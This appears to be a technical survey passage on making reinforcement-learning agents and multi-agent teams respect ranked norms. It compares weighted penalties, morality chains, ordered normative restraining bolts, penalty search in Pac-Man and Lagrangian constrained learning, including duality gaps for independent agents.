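No penalties work once the team can randomise. Suppose it uses C with probability $p$ and A otherwise. It then causes $0.01p$ injuries per run, so the strict order ranks this mixture below B however small $p$ is. The weighted reward does the same only if

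$$w_1 > 800 + \frac{100\,(w_2 - 6)}{p}$$

For $w_2 = 7$ and $p = 0.01$, the penalty for an injury must be above 10,800. For $p = 0.0001$, it must be above a million. The bound grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, and $w_2$ can't be 6 or less because B would then score at least as well as A. So for any fixed penalties the designer chooses, some mixture with a small enough $p$ will score above B, even though the priority order ranks it below B.

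Using a reward other than a weighted sum doesn't help either. Skalse and Abate prove that if any reward on the same states and actions reproduces a ranking based on several objectives, then a weighted sum of those objectives reproduces it too. They compare this with Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that, under certain assumptions, a group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences. A single reward can reproduce a strict priority order only in trivial cases, such as when all the objectives rank the policies in the same way. With similar exceptions, no single reward can reproduce a threshold rule such as "reach this level on the norm, then maximise the task".

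If only the optimal policy matters, the problem is almost trivial. Skalse and Abate note that any policy is optimal under some reward, provided that it chooses a definite action in each state and doesn't depend on the past. A designer could penalise every action that the policy wouldn't take, but would have to know the policy already.

Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter requirement because learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy. The reward then has to rank the policies that training might produce instead. With penalties of 801 and 50, a team that failed to discover A would settle on C, which injures people, rather than B, so the ranking of likely second-best policies is worth checking. The mixtures that no penalty can rank correctly matter less in practice, because they differ from a compliant policy by very few violations and a test might not detect the difference.

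### Morality chains

One way to calculate weights is to decide in advance which differences in compliance are too small to count. Rosen and colleagues do this in MoralityGym with morality chains, which are lists of norms in strict order of priority. Each norm in a chain has four parts:

- a description of the pattern to look for, such as the robot pushing someone to their death;
- a function that measures how far a policy shows that pattern;
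- a force, which is a whole number that no other norm in the chain shares and that fixes the norm's rank;
- a marker for whether the norm prescribes or prohibits the pattern.

From these parts, Rosen and colleagues calculate a compliance score $M_i(\pi)$ between 0 and 1 for each norm. The overall morality metric is the weighted average of these scores. The lowest norm, number $k$, has a weight of 1, and each higher norm gets its weight from the ones below it:

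$$w_{i-1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(1 + \sum_{j=i}^{k} w_j\Big)$$

The designer chooses $\beta$, the smallest difference in compliance that should count. This resembles the worst-case formula for penalties, with $\beta$ in place of the unknown gap. An improvement of $\beta$ on one norm then outweighs any combined change on all the lower-priority norms.

With $\beta = 0.01$ and two norms, the weights are 1 and 200. In the trolley dilemma with a switch and a bystander, one norm prohibits the robot from personally harming anyone, and the other tells it to minimise deaths. The metric gives these scores:

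| Robot's choice | Deaths | Score with personal harm ranked first | Score with deaths ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Reversing the chain changes the best choice from the switch to the push, as it should. But when personal harm ranks first, saving two lives raises the score by only 0.002. A score close to 1 therefore gives little information about any norm below the top one.

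The weights also grow quickly. The third norm has a weight of 20,200 and the fourth 2,040,200. The longest chain in the benchmark has seven norms, which takes the top weight to about 2.1 trillion. Neural networks commonly use numbers with about seven significant digits, so in a total that includes one violation of the top norm, rounding would remove full violations of the three lowest norms. The commercial solver Gurobi offers both weighted and ranked objectives, and its documentation page *Working With Multiple Objective* warns against extreme weights.

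A coarser resolution keeps the weights smaller. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first three are 1, 20 and 220. But an improvement on a lower-priority norm could then outweigh a rise of a few percentage points in how often the robot harms someone.

### What the benchmark found

Rosen and colleagues tested four learning methods, all with one agent, and a policy that acted at random. Plain PPO learned from the task reward alone. Shaped PPO learned from the task reward minus 50 times a combined cost, in which each norm's violations counted according to its weight in the chain. The other two methods, PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), maximised the task reward subject to a limit of zero on the same combined cost. Some of the average scores were:

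| Scenario | Top-ranked norm | Random | Plain PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Shaped PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push or switch, robot at risk | No personal harm to humans | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 |
| Push only, robot at risk | No personal harm to humans | 0.818 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.792 | 0.977 |
| Push or switch | Fewest humans harmed | 0.249 | 0.163 | 0.037 | 0.873 | 0.946 |
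| Seven-way switch | Fewest humans harmed | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.786 |

Shaped PPO had the highest score in all 14 combinations of scenario and chain that Rosen and colleagues list. Random play beat plain PPO in 12 of them and PPO-Lagrangian in 13.

Random play can score 0.955 because of the weights. When the first scenario involves only human bystanders, four norms apply, and the top one accounts for 99% of the score. To violate it, the robot has to get next to a person and push them at the right moment, which random moves probably seldom achieve. The score also excludes the task, so failing to reach the goal doesn't lower it. Plain PPO learned to protect the robot, whose destruction carries a 100-point penalty, and did badly on the norms that protect people.

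Shaped PPO probably leads because the robot can usually reach its goal without breaking the top norm. The weights rank the norms against one another but don't place them above the task. If the combined cost runs from 0 to 1, as it does when the weights are scaled to add up to 1, the penalty for breaking every norm is at most 50 points, while reaching the goal earns 100.

The lower norms have almost no effect on training. With the two-norm chain from the trolley table, flipping the switch to save two lives is worth $50 \times 0.4/201$, or about 0.1 points. The robot loses at least that much by taking one extra step. This fits Rosen and colleagues' observation that shaped PPO and CPO did very well on the highest norms, often at the expense of the lower ones.

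The cost also counts each prohibited event only once per episode. Once a robot has harmed one person by pushing them, it incurs no further cost under the same norm for pushing another, although a norm about the number of people harmed would still count the second person.

The constrained methods received one cost that combined the norms and expressed their ranking only as weights. In many dilemmas somebody comes to harm whatever the robot does, so no policy can keep that cost at zero. Rosen and colleagues did not test a lexicographic learner, which would apply the ranking directly, so their results show only that a well-chosen penalty beat the two constrained methods.

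### Ordered normative restraining bolts

A designer can avoid both guesswork and worst-case weights by calculating what each policy can actually gain from a violation. Neufeld and colleagues do this in the ordered normative restraining bolt, their 2025 method for deriving penalties from a ranking of the norms. The algorithm has three steps:

1. It computes a partial convex hull, which is the set of all policies that are best for some choice of positive penalties.
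2. From this set it picks the policy that the ranking puts first.
3. It finds the smallest penalties under which that policy beats all the others in the set.

The last step is a linear programme, a problem in which both the quantity to minimise and the conditions are linear. Let $\vec V^{\pi}(s)$ list the expected violations of each norm under policy $\pi$, with minus signs, followed by the expected task reward. With $\vec w = (r_1, \dots, r_N, 1)$, the algorithm solves

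$$\min\; r_1 + \dots + r_N \quad\text{subject to}\quad \vec w \cdot \vec V^{\pi^*}(s) \ge \vec w \cdot \vec V^{\pi}(s) + \epsilon$$

for every other policy $\pi$ in the hull and every state $s$, with all penalties positive. Here $\pi^*$ is the policy the ranking puts first and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. In the three-policy example with $\epsilon = 0.01$, the result is a penalty of 801 for an injury and 6.01 for a blocked staircase. If an episode always starts in the same state, the conditions for that state are enough.

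Neufeld and colleagues prove that a policy that respects the ranking always exists, even when norms conflict, and that every policy that is optimal under the computed penalties respects it. An ordinary Q-learner trained with these penalties will therefore respect the ranking if it finds an optimal policy. But with the smallest penalties, 801 and 6.01, A scores only a hundredth of a point more than each alternative, so a learner with slightly inaccurate estimates could easily choose C.

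### Why the lower norm got the larger penalty

In the main test, the merchant's top norm was to reach the market before sundown, and its second was to stay out of dangerous areas. The only way to the market went through one dangerous area, and a second lay on a route with more wood and ore. The algorithm set a penalty of 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the lower-ranked norm had almost four times the penalty of the higher one.

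This happens because each penalty only has to make up for what the task reward lacks. The merchant earns reward by selling goods at the market, so it already has a reason to go there, and the penalty for the deadline norm can be small. The danger norm works against the reward, because the second area leads to more goods.

The first dangerous area shows how the two penalties work together. If we ignore discounting, the merchant loses 57.5 points by going through it and 15.5 points by staying home and missing the deadline. It therefore goes as long as the trip earns more than the 42-point difference. After 10,000 training episodes, the merchant went through the first area, reached the market in time and avoided the second dangerous area. With only the danger norm in force, it circled near its home until the episode ended.

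The task reward therefore helps to enforce the top norm, which makes the penalties fragile. Suppose the trip earned 50 points and a cautious designer doubled both penalties, to 31 and 115. The merchant would then need to earn 84 points to make the trip worthwhile, so it would stay at home and break the highest-ranked norm. A lexicographic learner doesn't have this problem, because it never adds the penalties for different norms together.

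The algorithm also calculated penalties for the merchant that must hand over its goods when bandits attack. The penalties were 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for keeping the goods, a little over half the hand-tuned values of 5 and 120. The merchant behaved the same way under both sets of penalties.

### Suspending a norm

Because the learner keeps a separate table of Q-values for each norm, an operator can suspend a norm without training the agent again. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

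$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) + \sum_i r_i\, f_i(t)\, Q_i(s,a)$$

where $Q_i$ is the expected number of violations of norm $i$ with a minus sign, and $f_i(t)$ is 1 while the norm is in force and 0 while it is not. The designer may have to solve the linear programme again to get suitable penalties for the remaining norms, but can reuse the convex hull.

Neufeld and colleagues tested this with a prohibition on cutting wood, which carried a penalty of 88.1. After 15 steps, a permission to cut one tree came into force, with an equal reward. The merchant did not cut the first tree it passed, cut the second once the permission applied, and then cut no others.

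An incident commander could use the same mechanism to lift the rule against sharing a staircase during an evacuation. But the stored values are based on the assumption that the agent will keep behaving as it did in training, when the norm was in force. Once the norm is suspended, the agent improves its next action on that assumption, so the resulting policy may not be the best one for the new set of norms. This could matter more the longer the suspension lasts.

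### The cost of the calculation

Computing the convex hull can take a lot of time and memory because the hull can contain as many as $|A|^{|S|}$ policies, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ is the number of states after the automata have multiplied them. For the merchant's deadline and danger norms, the calculation took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and needed up to 256 GB of memory. The other examples ran on a machine with 16 GB. Neufeld and colleagues computed the hull with a form of value iteration, a planning method that uses the environment's transition probabilities. The Q-learning that follows doesn't need those probabilities.

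A team would make this much worse. With four robots, the bound would depend on 625 joint actions instead of a single robot's five, and the state would have to include every robot's position.

### Searching for penalties in Pac-Man

In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues replaced the exact calculation with a search for penalties so that they could train neural networks in a larger environment, a version of the arcade game Pac-Man. The maze is 5 by 18 squares, with 55 food pellets and two ghosts that move at random. The agent earns 10 points for each food pellet and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 500 if a ghost catches it. Eating either of the two power pellets lets the agent eat ghosts for a short time, for 200 points each.

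The norms forbid some of this profitable behaviour or demand it at a particular time:

- *Vegan* prohibits eating ghosts.
- *Vegetarian* is the same prohibition with a permission to eat the blue ghost.
- *Hungry* obliges the agent to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.
- *Penalty* obliges it to stop for one turn after eating a ghost, as a contrary-to-duty obligation.

For each set of norms, a search program tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000. It trained five policies with each combination, tested them on 1,000 games each and scored them with the weakened lexicographic order, using $b = 10$. Training one policy for 20 million steps took about five hours on one core, so a search with runs of that length takes about 2,500 core-hours. This is a lot of compute, but the method scales to larger environments than the convex hull does.

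Neufeld and colleagues then trained 20 new policies with the selected penalties and tested each on 10,000 games. They used two learning methods, PPO and a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table:

| Norms in force | Learner | *Hungry* violations per game | Ghosts eaten against *vegan*, per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 0.65 | 3.71 | 84% |
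| None | PPO | 0.73 | 3.64 | 85% |
| *Vegan* | DQN | not in force | 0.009 | 93% |
| *Vegan* | PPO | not in force | 0.005 | 89% |
| *Hungry* above *vegan* | DQN | 0.41 | 0.09 | 18% |
| *Hungry* above *vegan* | PPO | 0.04 | 1.03 | 82% |

Both learners followed the simple prohibition in nearly every game. DQN's average score fell by about 620 points, from 1,490 to 869. This was less than the roughly 740 points per game it had been earning from ghosts, partly because it won more often. Two earlier methods that correct a policy with logical planning had 0.06 and 0.19 *vegan* violations per game.

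PPO and DQN handled the conflict between *hungry* and *vegan* differently. An agent that respects the ranking eats exactly one ghost. PPO came close to this, eating more than one in only 5.6% of games. DQN broke the higher-ranked norm in 41% of games and ate at most one ghost per ten games. So in about half its games it neither ate a ghost nor missed the deadline, which can happen only if the game ends before the score reaches 100. Those games count as compliant for the same reason that a rescue team complies when its episode ends before the alarm.

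With the contrary-to-duty obligation added, the agents almost always stopped for a turn after eating a ghost. PPO failed to stop 0.003 times per game, and DQN never failed. Learning from screen images was harder. The agents learned *vegan*, *vegetarian* and *hungry* separately, but training failed when *hungry* was combined with a rule against eating ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay between failing to eat a ghost and the penalty at 100 points.

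### What a weaker order bought

With $b = 10$ and *hungry* ranked above *vegetarian*, the selection score gives *hungry* a weight of 100, *vegetarian* a weight of 10 and the task a weight of 1. These weights are much closer together than those of a three-norm morality chain, which are 20,200, 200 and 1. Lowering $b$ greatly improved compliance with *vegetarian* but slightly reduced compliance with *hungry*. It also slightly reduced the game score, because the agent ate fewer ghosts.

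With PPO, a second set of penalties for the same norms raised *hungry* violations from 4.8% to 6.8% of games and lowered *vegetarian* violations from 0.40 to 0.34 per game. At $b = 10$, the increase on the higher-priority norm outweighs the improvement on the lower one. With DQN, the second set reduced *hungry* violations from 17% to 8% of games and *vegetarian* violations from 0.21 to 0.05 per game, while the average score dropped by only 40 points.

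The DQN result also shows that the search did not select the best penalties available, since the second set is clearly better by the search's own scoring rule. The search judged each combination by five policies, and with 100 combinations to compare, one can easily score highest by luck. Neufeld and colleagues retrained the policies before reporting results to account for this bias. In the merchant's world, where the exact answer was known, the search found different penalties from the convex-hull method but arrived at the same behaviour.

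### Weights for a team

The experiments with morality chains, ordered bolts and Pac-Man all used a single agent, but large enough penalties also exist for a team with finitely many deterministic joint policies. One of those policies is best under the ranking, and some set of penalties makes it best under the combined reward too.

When each robot learns for itself, finding that joint policy is a separate problem. A team can get stuck in a poor Nash equilibrium, like the two robots that both go to the wrong wing for a stretcher, and neither robot can infer from larger penalties that the other is ready to change course. Researchers have searched for an ethical weight in a game with several agents, where the weight must work for each agent's choices as well as the group's.

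## Limits on violations instead of strict priority

A designer may be able to set a limit on injuries without knowing how many points to deduct for each one. In constrained learning, the designer sets that limit and the algorithm adjusts the penalty during training until the team meets it.

### The constrained cooperative Markov game

Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, add two parts to the cooperative Markov game: a cost function $c(s, \mathbf{a}) \ge 0$ and a violation budget $d$. With several norms, each norm $i$ has its own cost and budget, and the team's problem is

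$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} c_i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big] \le d_i \;\text{ for every norm } i$$

where $J_R$ is the task objective. The norm automata can supply the costs. If $c_i$ is their violation signal $v_i$, the left-hand side is the expected number of violations per run. Zheng and colleagues' general definition discounts costs in the same way as rewards, which makes late violations cheap. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, leave costs undiscounted, as here.

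A budget limits the average number of violations per run. A team that may block an average of 0.5 staircases per run can block one staircase in every second run, or 50 in one run out of a hundred. If a norm must hold in every run, its budget has to be zero, or another mechanism, such as a shield, has to prevent violations.

### Budgets compared with a priority order

In the three-policy example, A violates nothing and earns 2, B blocks one staircase and earns 8, and C causes 0.01 injuries per run and earns 10. The best choice depends on the two budgets:

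| Injury budget | Blocked-staircase budget | Best choice | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0 | C | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | B | 8 |
| 0.005 | 0 | A or C, by coin toss | 6 |

The strict order selects A in every case. Budgets let the designer accept a stated amount of violation without ranking the norms or assigning them point values. This amount is fixed, whereas a slack changes with the best achievable value.

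As with a slack, the team has no reason to do better than its budget. A strict order does give it a reason, and also provides guidance when the team can't keep all the norms. Suppose a locked door rules out A. No policy then meets budgets of 0 and 0, and the constrained problem has no solution. The strict order still selects B. (The constrained learners in MoralityGym faced this difficulty in dilemmas where somebody always comes to harm.)

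### Learning the penalty during training

Most constrained methods use a Lagrangian, which combines the task objective and the cost. For one norm with expected cost $J_C$, it is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is the current penalty for each unit of cost. Training repeats four steps:

1. The team acts under its current joint policy, and the algorithm records rewards and costs.
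2. The algorithm improves the policy for the reward $R - \lambda c$, using any ordinary learning method.
3. It estimates $J_C$ and compares it with the budget.
4. It updates the multiplier to $\max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

Suppose both budgets in the three-policy example are zero. The team starts with C, so the penalties rise until the injury penalty exceeds 800 and the blocking penalty exceeds 6, the same thresholds above which fixed penalties make A the best policy. The penalties never fall, because no policy can have fewer than zero violations.

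With an injury budget of 0.005, the injury penalty hovers around 800. It rises when it is below 800, because the team then chooses C and exceeds the budget, and falls when it is above 800, because the team then chooses A and stays under budget. At exactly 800, A, C and every mixture of the two have the same score, even though only mixtures that use C at most half the time meet the budget. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same problem for an agent that has to visit two areas. At the best multipliers, both areas give the same reward, so a policy that never leaves one of them also maximises the Lagrangian. The paper therefore uses a two-step method instead of searching for a single best set of multipliers.

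The update gives poor results when no policy meets the budgets. Suppose A is unavailable and both budgets are zero. Each round with B raises the penalty for blocking by $\eta$ and lowers B's score by $\eta$. C injures someone in one run out of a hundred, so each round with C raises the injury penalty by only $0.01\eta$ and lowers C's score by $0.0001\eta$. The team therefore ends up using C about 10,000 times as often as B, which keeps the two scores level. Under the priority order, the team would have chosen B every time. A designer who uses budgets therefore needs a separate rule for cases where they can't all be met.

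### Multipliers for a team

*Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Diddigi, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first actor-critic methods for constrained teams. An actor-critic method trains a policy (the actor) using a value estimate (the critic). The paper nests one such pair inside another. The inner pair improves the team's policy for the current multipliers. The outer pair changes more slowly, estimating the expected violations and adjusting the multipliers.

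They built three versions. The first controls the whole team centrally. In the second, each agent learns separately and keeps its own multipliers. The third uses centralised training and decentralised execution, with shared critics and a separate policy for each agent. In one test, two agents crossed a 4-by-4 grid to the same target, with a limit of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 on how often they could enter the same square. With all three versions, the agents reached the target within ten steps from any starting point.

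In 2021, Gu and colleagues introduced two methods that researchers still use as baselines. In multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO), agents update their policies in turn, each accounting for the earlier updates. Each agent looks for the small policy change that most improves the reward while keeping the team's estimated cost within budget. If no such change exists, it takes a step that reduces the cost. The idealised procedure has guarantees for both reward and cost, but Zheng and colleagues note that sampling errors and approximations leave practical neural policies without a guarantee for individual runs. The second, simpler method, MAPPO-Lagrangian, extends MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, by subtracting an adjustable multiple of the cost from the reward.

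Shmueli and Shperberg tested how much the multiplier matters. Their method, CA-MAMBA, learns a simulator of the environment and trains the team mostly on simulated episodes. In one test, eight soldiers fought eight enemies in the video game StarCraft with a casualty limit of zero. The casualty count included the soldiers lost and, if any enemies remained at the end, the survivors too, so a team couldn't lower its count by hiding.

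| Multiplier | Average cost | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% |
| Learned from real episodes (reached 0.54) | 2.05 | 95% |
| Learned from simulated episodes (reached 0.22) | 2.49 | 95% |

With the multiplier fixed at 5, the soldiers learned to avoid combat before they had learned to win, and nearly every battle ran out of time at the maximum cost. The learned multipliers avoided this but rose slowly, and the multiplier that used simulated episodes was even lower. In 17 of 18 runs across two tasks, the simulator predicted less cost than the team incurred, typically by about a third in the tests with a learned multiplier. However, the difference between 2.05 and 2.49 is small given the spread across only three runs per setting.

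No multiplier in the table met the zero budget. Across 12 StarCraft tasks with budgets above zero, CA-MAMBA met the budget in 5 after 100,000 steps of real experience. MAPPO-Lagrangian met it in 5 after a million steps and in 8 after five million, while MACPO needed five million steps to meet it in 5. So a designer who trains a team with a budget still has to measure the team's actual violations afterwards.

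### Two robots and a corridor

Teams face a further difficulty that a single agent doesn't. Suppose two robots must work together to carry a casualty out through a corridor that evacuees also need. Each robot chooses to stay (0) or enter (1). If either enters, the corridor is blocked, which counts as one violation. The team receives a reward of 1 only if both enter. It is allowed to block the corridor in at most half its runs on average, so $d = 0.5$.

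If the robots share a coin toss, they can both enter on heads and both stay on tails. They then earn 0.5 on average and use up the budget exactly. No policy can do better within the budget, because every rescue also blocks the corridor, so the expected reward cannot exceed the expected cost.

Now suppose each robot tosses its own coin. The first enters with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, so the expected reward is $pq$. The corridor stays clear only if both stay, so the budget requires

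$$1 - (1-p)(1-q) \le 0.5, \quad\text{or}\quad (1-p)(1-q) \ge 0.5$$

The best independent policy uses the whole budget. Write $x = 1-p$ and $y = 1-q$, with $xy = 0.5$. The reward becomes

$$pq = (1-x)(1-y) = 1.5 - (x + y)$$

Two positive numbers with a product of 0.5 have the smallest sum, $\sqrt{2}$, when they are equal. The reward is therefore at most $1.5 - \sqrt{2} \approx 0.086$, when each robot enters about 29% of the time. The robots lose so much because only one robot enters in most of their blocked runs.

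The Lagrangian doesn't reflect this loss. For a given $\lambda$, the three outcomes have these scores:

| Robots' choice | Reward | Cost | Score, $r - \lambda(c - 0.5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay | 0 | 0 | $0.5\lambda$ |
| Both enter | 1 | 1 | $1 - 0.5\lambda$ |
| One enters | 0 | 1 | $-0.5\lambda$ |

For every $\lambda$, either "both stay" or "both enter" has the highest score, and the robots can do either without a shared coin. The larger of those two scores is lowest at $\lambda = 1$, where both equal 0.5. This minimum is the Lagrangian bound, an upper limit on what any team within the budget can earn. Robots with a shared coin reach the bound, while independent robots earn at most 0.086. The duality gap for the independent robots is the difference between these two values, $\sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.414$.

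The same scores explain why the multiplier $\lambda$ can oscillate. When $\lambda$ is below 1, both robots enter and exceed the budget, so $\lambda$ rises. When it is above 1, both stay, which is under budget, so $\lambda$ falls. If $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $\eta = 0.1$, it reaches 1 after 20 rounds, and the robots then keep switching between entering, which breaks the budget, and staying, which rescues nobody.

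The learner never settles on the best independent policy. Because that policy's expected violations equal the limit, it scores 0.086 at every $\lambda$, while one of the other two plans always scores at least 0.5. Small gradient steps don't solve the problem. At $\lambda \approx 0.41$, neither robot can improve the score by changing only its own probability of entering, but the score rises if both become slightly more willing to enter, or both slightly less, so training drifts away from the policy.

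A single agent's multiplier can also hover around the best value, as it did with the budget of 0.005. But a single agent can choose between its two policies by coin toss, and that mixture is the solution. Independent robots would need to share the result of each toss, which a designer could arrange by loading identical lists of random numbers onto them before they set out.

If the budget for the corridor is zero, the duality gap closes. The only permitted plan is for both robots to stay, which earns 0, and for any $\lambda \ge 1$ the highest score is also 0. The gap also closes in any finite problem where all the budgets are zero and some policy meets them. A coin toss between several plans avoids all violations only if each plan does, so the team does at least as well by always using the best of them. A large enough finite penalty then gives the best violation-free plan the highest score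 overall. The duality gap is therefore a problem for norms that allow some violations, but not for absolute prohibitions that the team can keep.

### The published gap and later work

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that a single agent with a sufficiently general class of policies has no duality gap. Researchers then used multipliers for teams without proving that the same was true for them. Chen, Huang and Zhou proved in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR 2024) that teams can have a duality gap.

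Their proof is based on how often the team takes each joint action in each state. For a single agent, averaging two achievable sets of frequencies gives another achievable set, so the constrained problem is a linear programme. When agents randomise independently, the frequencies must also satisfy quadratic equations, which rule out many of those averages. In the corridor, for example, averaging "both stay" and "both enter" requires the robots always to act alike, but if each robot independently enters half the time, they act differently in half the runs. Chen and colleagues show that the gap is positive exactly when every best joint policy requires the agents to coordinate their random choices.

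In their two-agent example, the team earns 1 whenever the agents match, and each of the two ways to match counts towards a different safety requirement. The best independent policy has a value of 1.25, but the Lagrangian bound is 2, so the gap is 0.75. When they ran the multiplier method, it alternated between "both 0" and "both 1", each of which failed one of the requirements. Under their general guarantee for the method, a weighted total of the violations can remain as large as twice the gap, however long training lasts. Diddigi and colleagues had expected the policy at the best multipliers to be nearly optimal and within the limits.

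Chen and colleagues also propose a method without multipliers. In each round, it checks the constraints in random order. If one fails by more than a set tolerance, the agents improve that one; if none does, they improve the task reward. In the first example, it came close to the best independent policy from suitable starting points. In a second example, it never met the constraint from certain starting points, while the multiplier method found the best policy in one round. The multiplier-free method's error depends on how much the value of a joint action differs from the sum of the agents' separate contributions, so it suits tasks where each agent's effect is largely independent of the others'.

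Several papers have approached the problem in other ways:

- Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, solve a constrained problem for one agent at a time, and their algorithm provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in small finite problems. In the corridor, "both stay" is a Nash equilibrium because a robot that enters alone earns nothing, so this guarantee would be compatible with a reward of 0.
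- *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) accepts the gap and adds the error from representing policies with a limited set of parameters. The bound on the joint policy's error is the sum of the individual agents' errors, so it grows with the team.
- Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies*, let each agent's policy depend on its neighbours' states and policy parameters. This helps agents respond to one another, but in the corridor a robot that knows its partner enters 29% of the time still doesn't know what the partner will do in this run.

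An earlier paper, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023), proves that the gap is zero for teams with partial observations, using a theorem that requires a convex set of policies. This need not contradict Chen and colleagues, because whether the gap is zero depends on which policies the team may use. In the corridor, the rewards and costs that the robots can achieve form a convex set if they share a coin flip, but not if they act independently.

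*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still cites the single-agent theorem to justify using multipliers for a team. The theorem applies if the team chooses its joint action as one decision-maker would, but not if the agents randomise independently. Shmueli and Shperberg cite the 2024 result and make no claim that depends on a zero gap. They attribute their method's failure to stay within the limits to a multiplier that adjusts slowly and to underestimated costs. Nobody has yet shown how much of the violation in a large task comes from the gap.

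### Dividing a joint cost among agents

A single multiplier sets the penalty for the whole team but doesn't show which agent should change its behaviour. Suppose three robots are pushing a package towards an obstacle. One should push sideways while the other two keep going. If all three receive the same penalty, the two that are making progress also learn to stop, and the team can get stuck.

Zheng and colleagues designed SafeDiSTL to divide the cost according to each robot's influence. They write the norm in signal temporal logic, which is related to linear temporal logic and measures by how much a run satisfies or breaks a formula. For "always keep the package 2 cm clear of obstacles", the cost of a run is the largest shortfall at any step. SafeDiSTL adds to the team's cost only when the shortfall exceeds its previous maximum, and it adds only the excess. If the shortfall over five steps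 is 0, 2, 1, 5 and 3 cm, the added costs are 0, 2, 0, 3 and 0, which sum to the maximum of 5.

To divide a charge, the algorithm calculates how strongly a small change in each robot's action would have affected the norm's margin over the whole run. This requires a simulator whose equations can be differentiated. If $z_{i,t}$ is the size of robot $i$'s influence at step $t$, $N$ is the number of robots and $\Delta c_t$ is the team's charge, robot $i$ receives

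$$\tilde c_{i,t} = N\,\Delta c_t\,\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}}$$

If the robots' influences at the fourth step are in the ratio 4 : 1 : 1, they receive charges of 6, 1.5 and 1.5, which average 3, the same as the team's charge. Each robot learns from the shared task reward minus $\lambda$ times its own charges, while the algorithm updates $\lambda$ from the undivided team cost. The shares therefore affect how each robot learns, but they do not change the budget or determine who is responsible for a violation.

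Zheng and colleagues tested SafeDiSTL on pushing a package around one to three obstacles and on guiding four robots through narrow passages without losing radio contact. The table gives the percentage of test runs in which the team reached its goal without any violation, averaged over six training runs. "Equal shares" is the best of four variants that divide the cost equally:

| Task | MAPPO, no constraint | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Equal shares | SafeDiSTL |
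|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package, 1 obstacle | 8.8 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 35.6 |
| Package, 2 obstacles | 2.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.2 |
| Package, 3 obstacles | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| Navigation | 0.8 | 4.4 | 32.8 | 12.0 | 43.9 |

With one obstacle, SafeDiSTL succeeded about five times as often as MAPPO-Lagrangian. The comparison with equal shares is better evidence that the division helps, because MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian also differ from SafeDiSTL in other ways, such as training a separate network for each robot. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL's success rate fell to 3.5%, and the package stayed clear of the obstacles in only 17% of runs. The equal-share variants kept it clear in 50% to 71% of runs but almost never delivered it. In navigation, SafeDiSTL's gain of 11 percentage points over MAPPO-Lagrangian came from reaching the goal more often, since the two methods kept radio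 contact at about the same rate.

In the third task, traffic control, six districts decide how many vehicles to let into a shared city centre. SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many trips as unconstrained MAPPO, compared with 48% for MACPO and 43% for MAPPO-Lagrangian. It exceeded the centre's limit for 0.3% as much time as unconstrained MAPPO. But one of the equal-share variants completed 79% as many trips as unconstrained MAPPO and exceeded the limit for 0.5% as much time. Dividing the cost according to influence therefore doesn't explain the improvement over the older methods in this task.

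Because the method's cost is the largest shortfall, a team that has already run 5 cm into an obstacle adds nothing to its cost with further collisions of up to 5 cm. A norm about the number of collisions would need a different cost. Each robot's share of the cost depends on the size of its influence but not its direction, so a robot that pulled the package away from the obstacle could be assigned as large a share as one that pushed it in. All the tests took place in simulation.

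*Who Bears the Burden?* (Cao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) divides a penalty by choosing the shares that lead to the highest total reward, rather than by influence. Its agents have individual rewards, so the results don't apply directly to a team with a single shared reward. The algorithm, LiRA, keeps one multiplier $\lambda$ for the shared limit and gives agent $i$ a penalty weight of $N\lambda\rho_i$, where the shares $\rho_i$ add up to 1. To adjust the shares, it makes several temporary copies of the learners, trains them for a few updates and estimates which change in the shares would raise the total reward.

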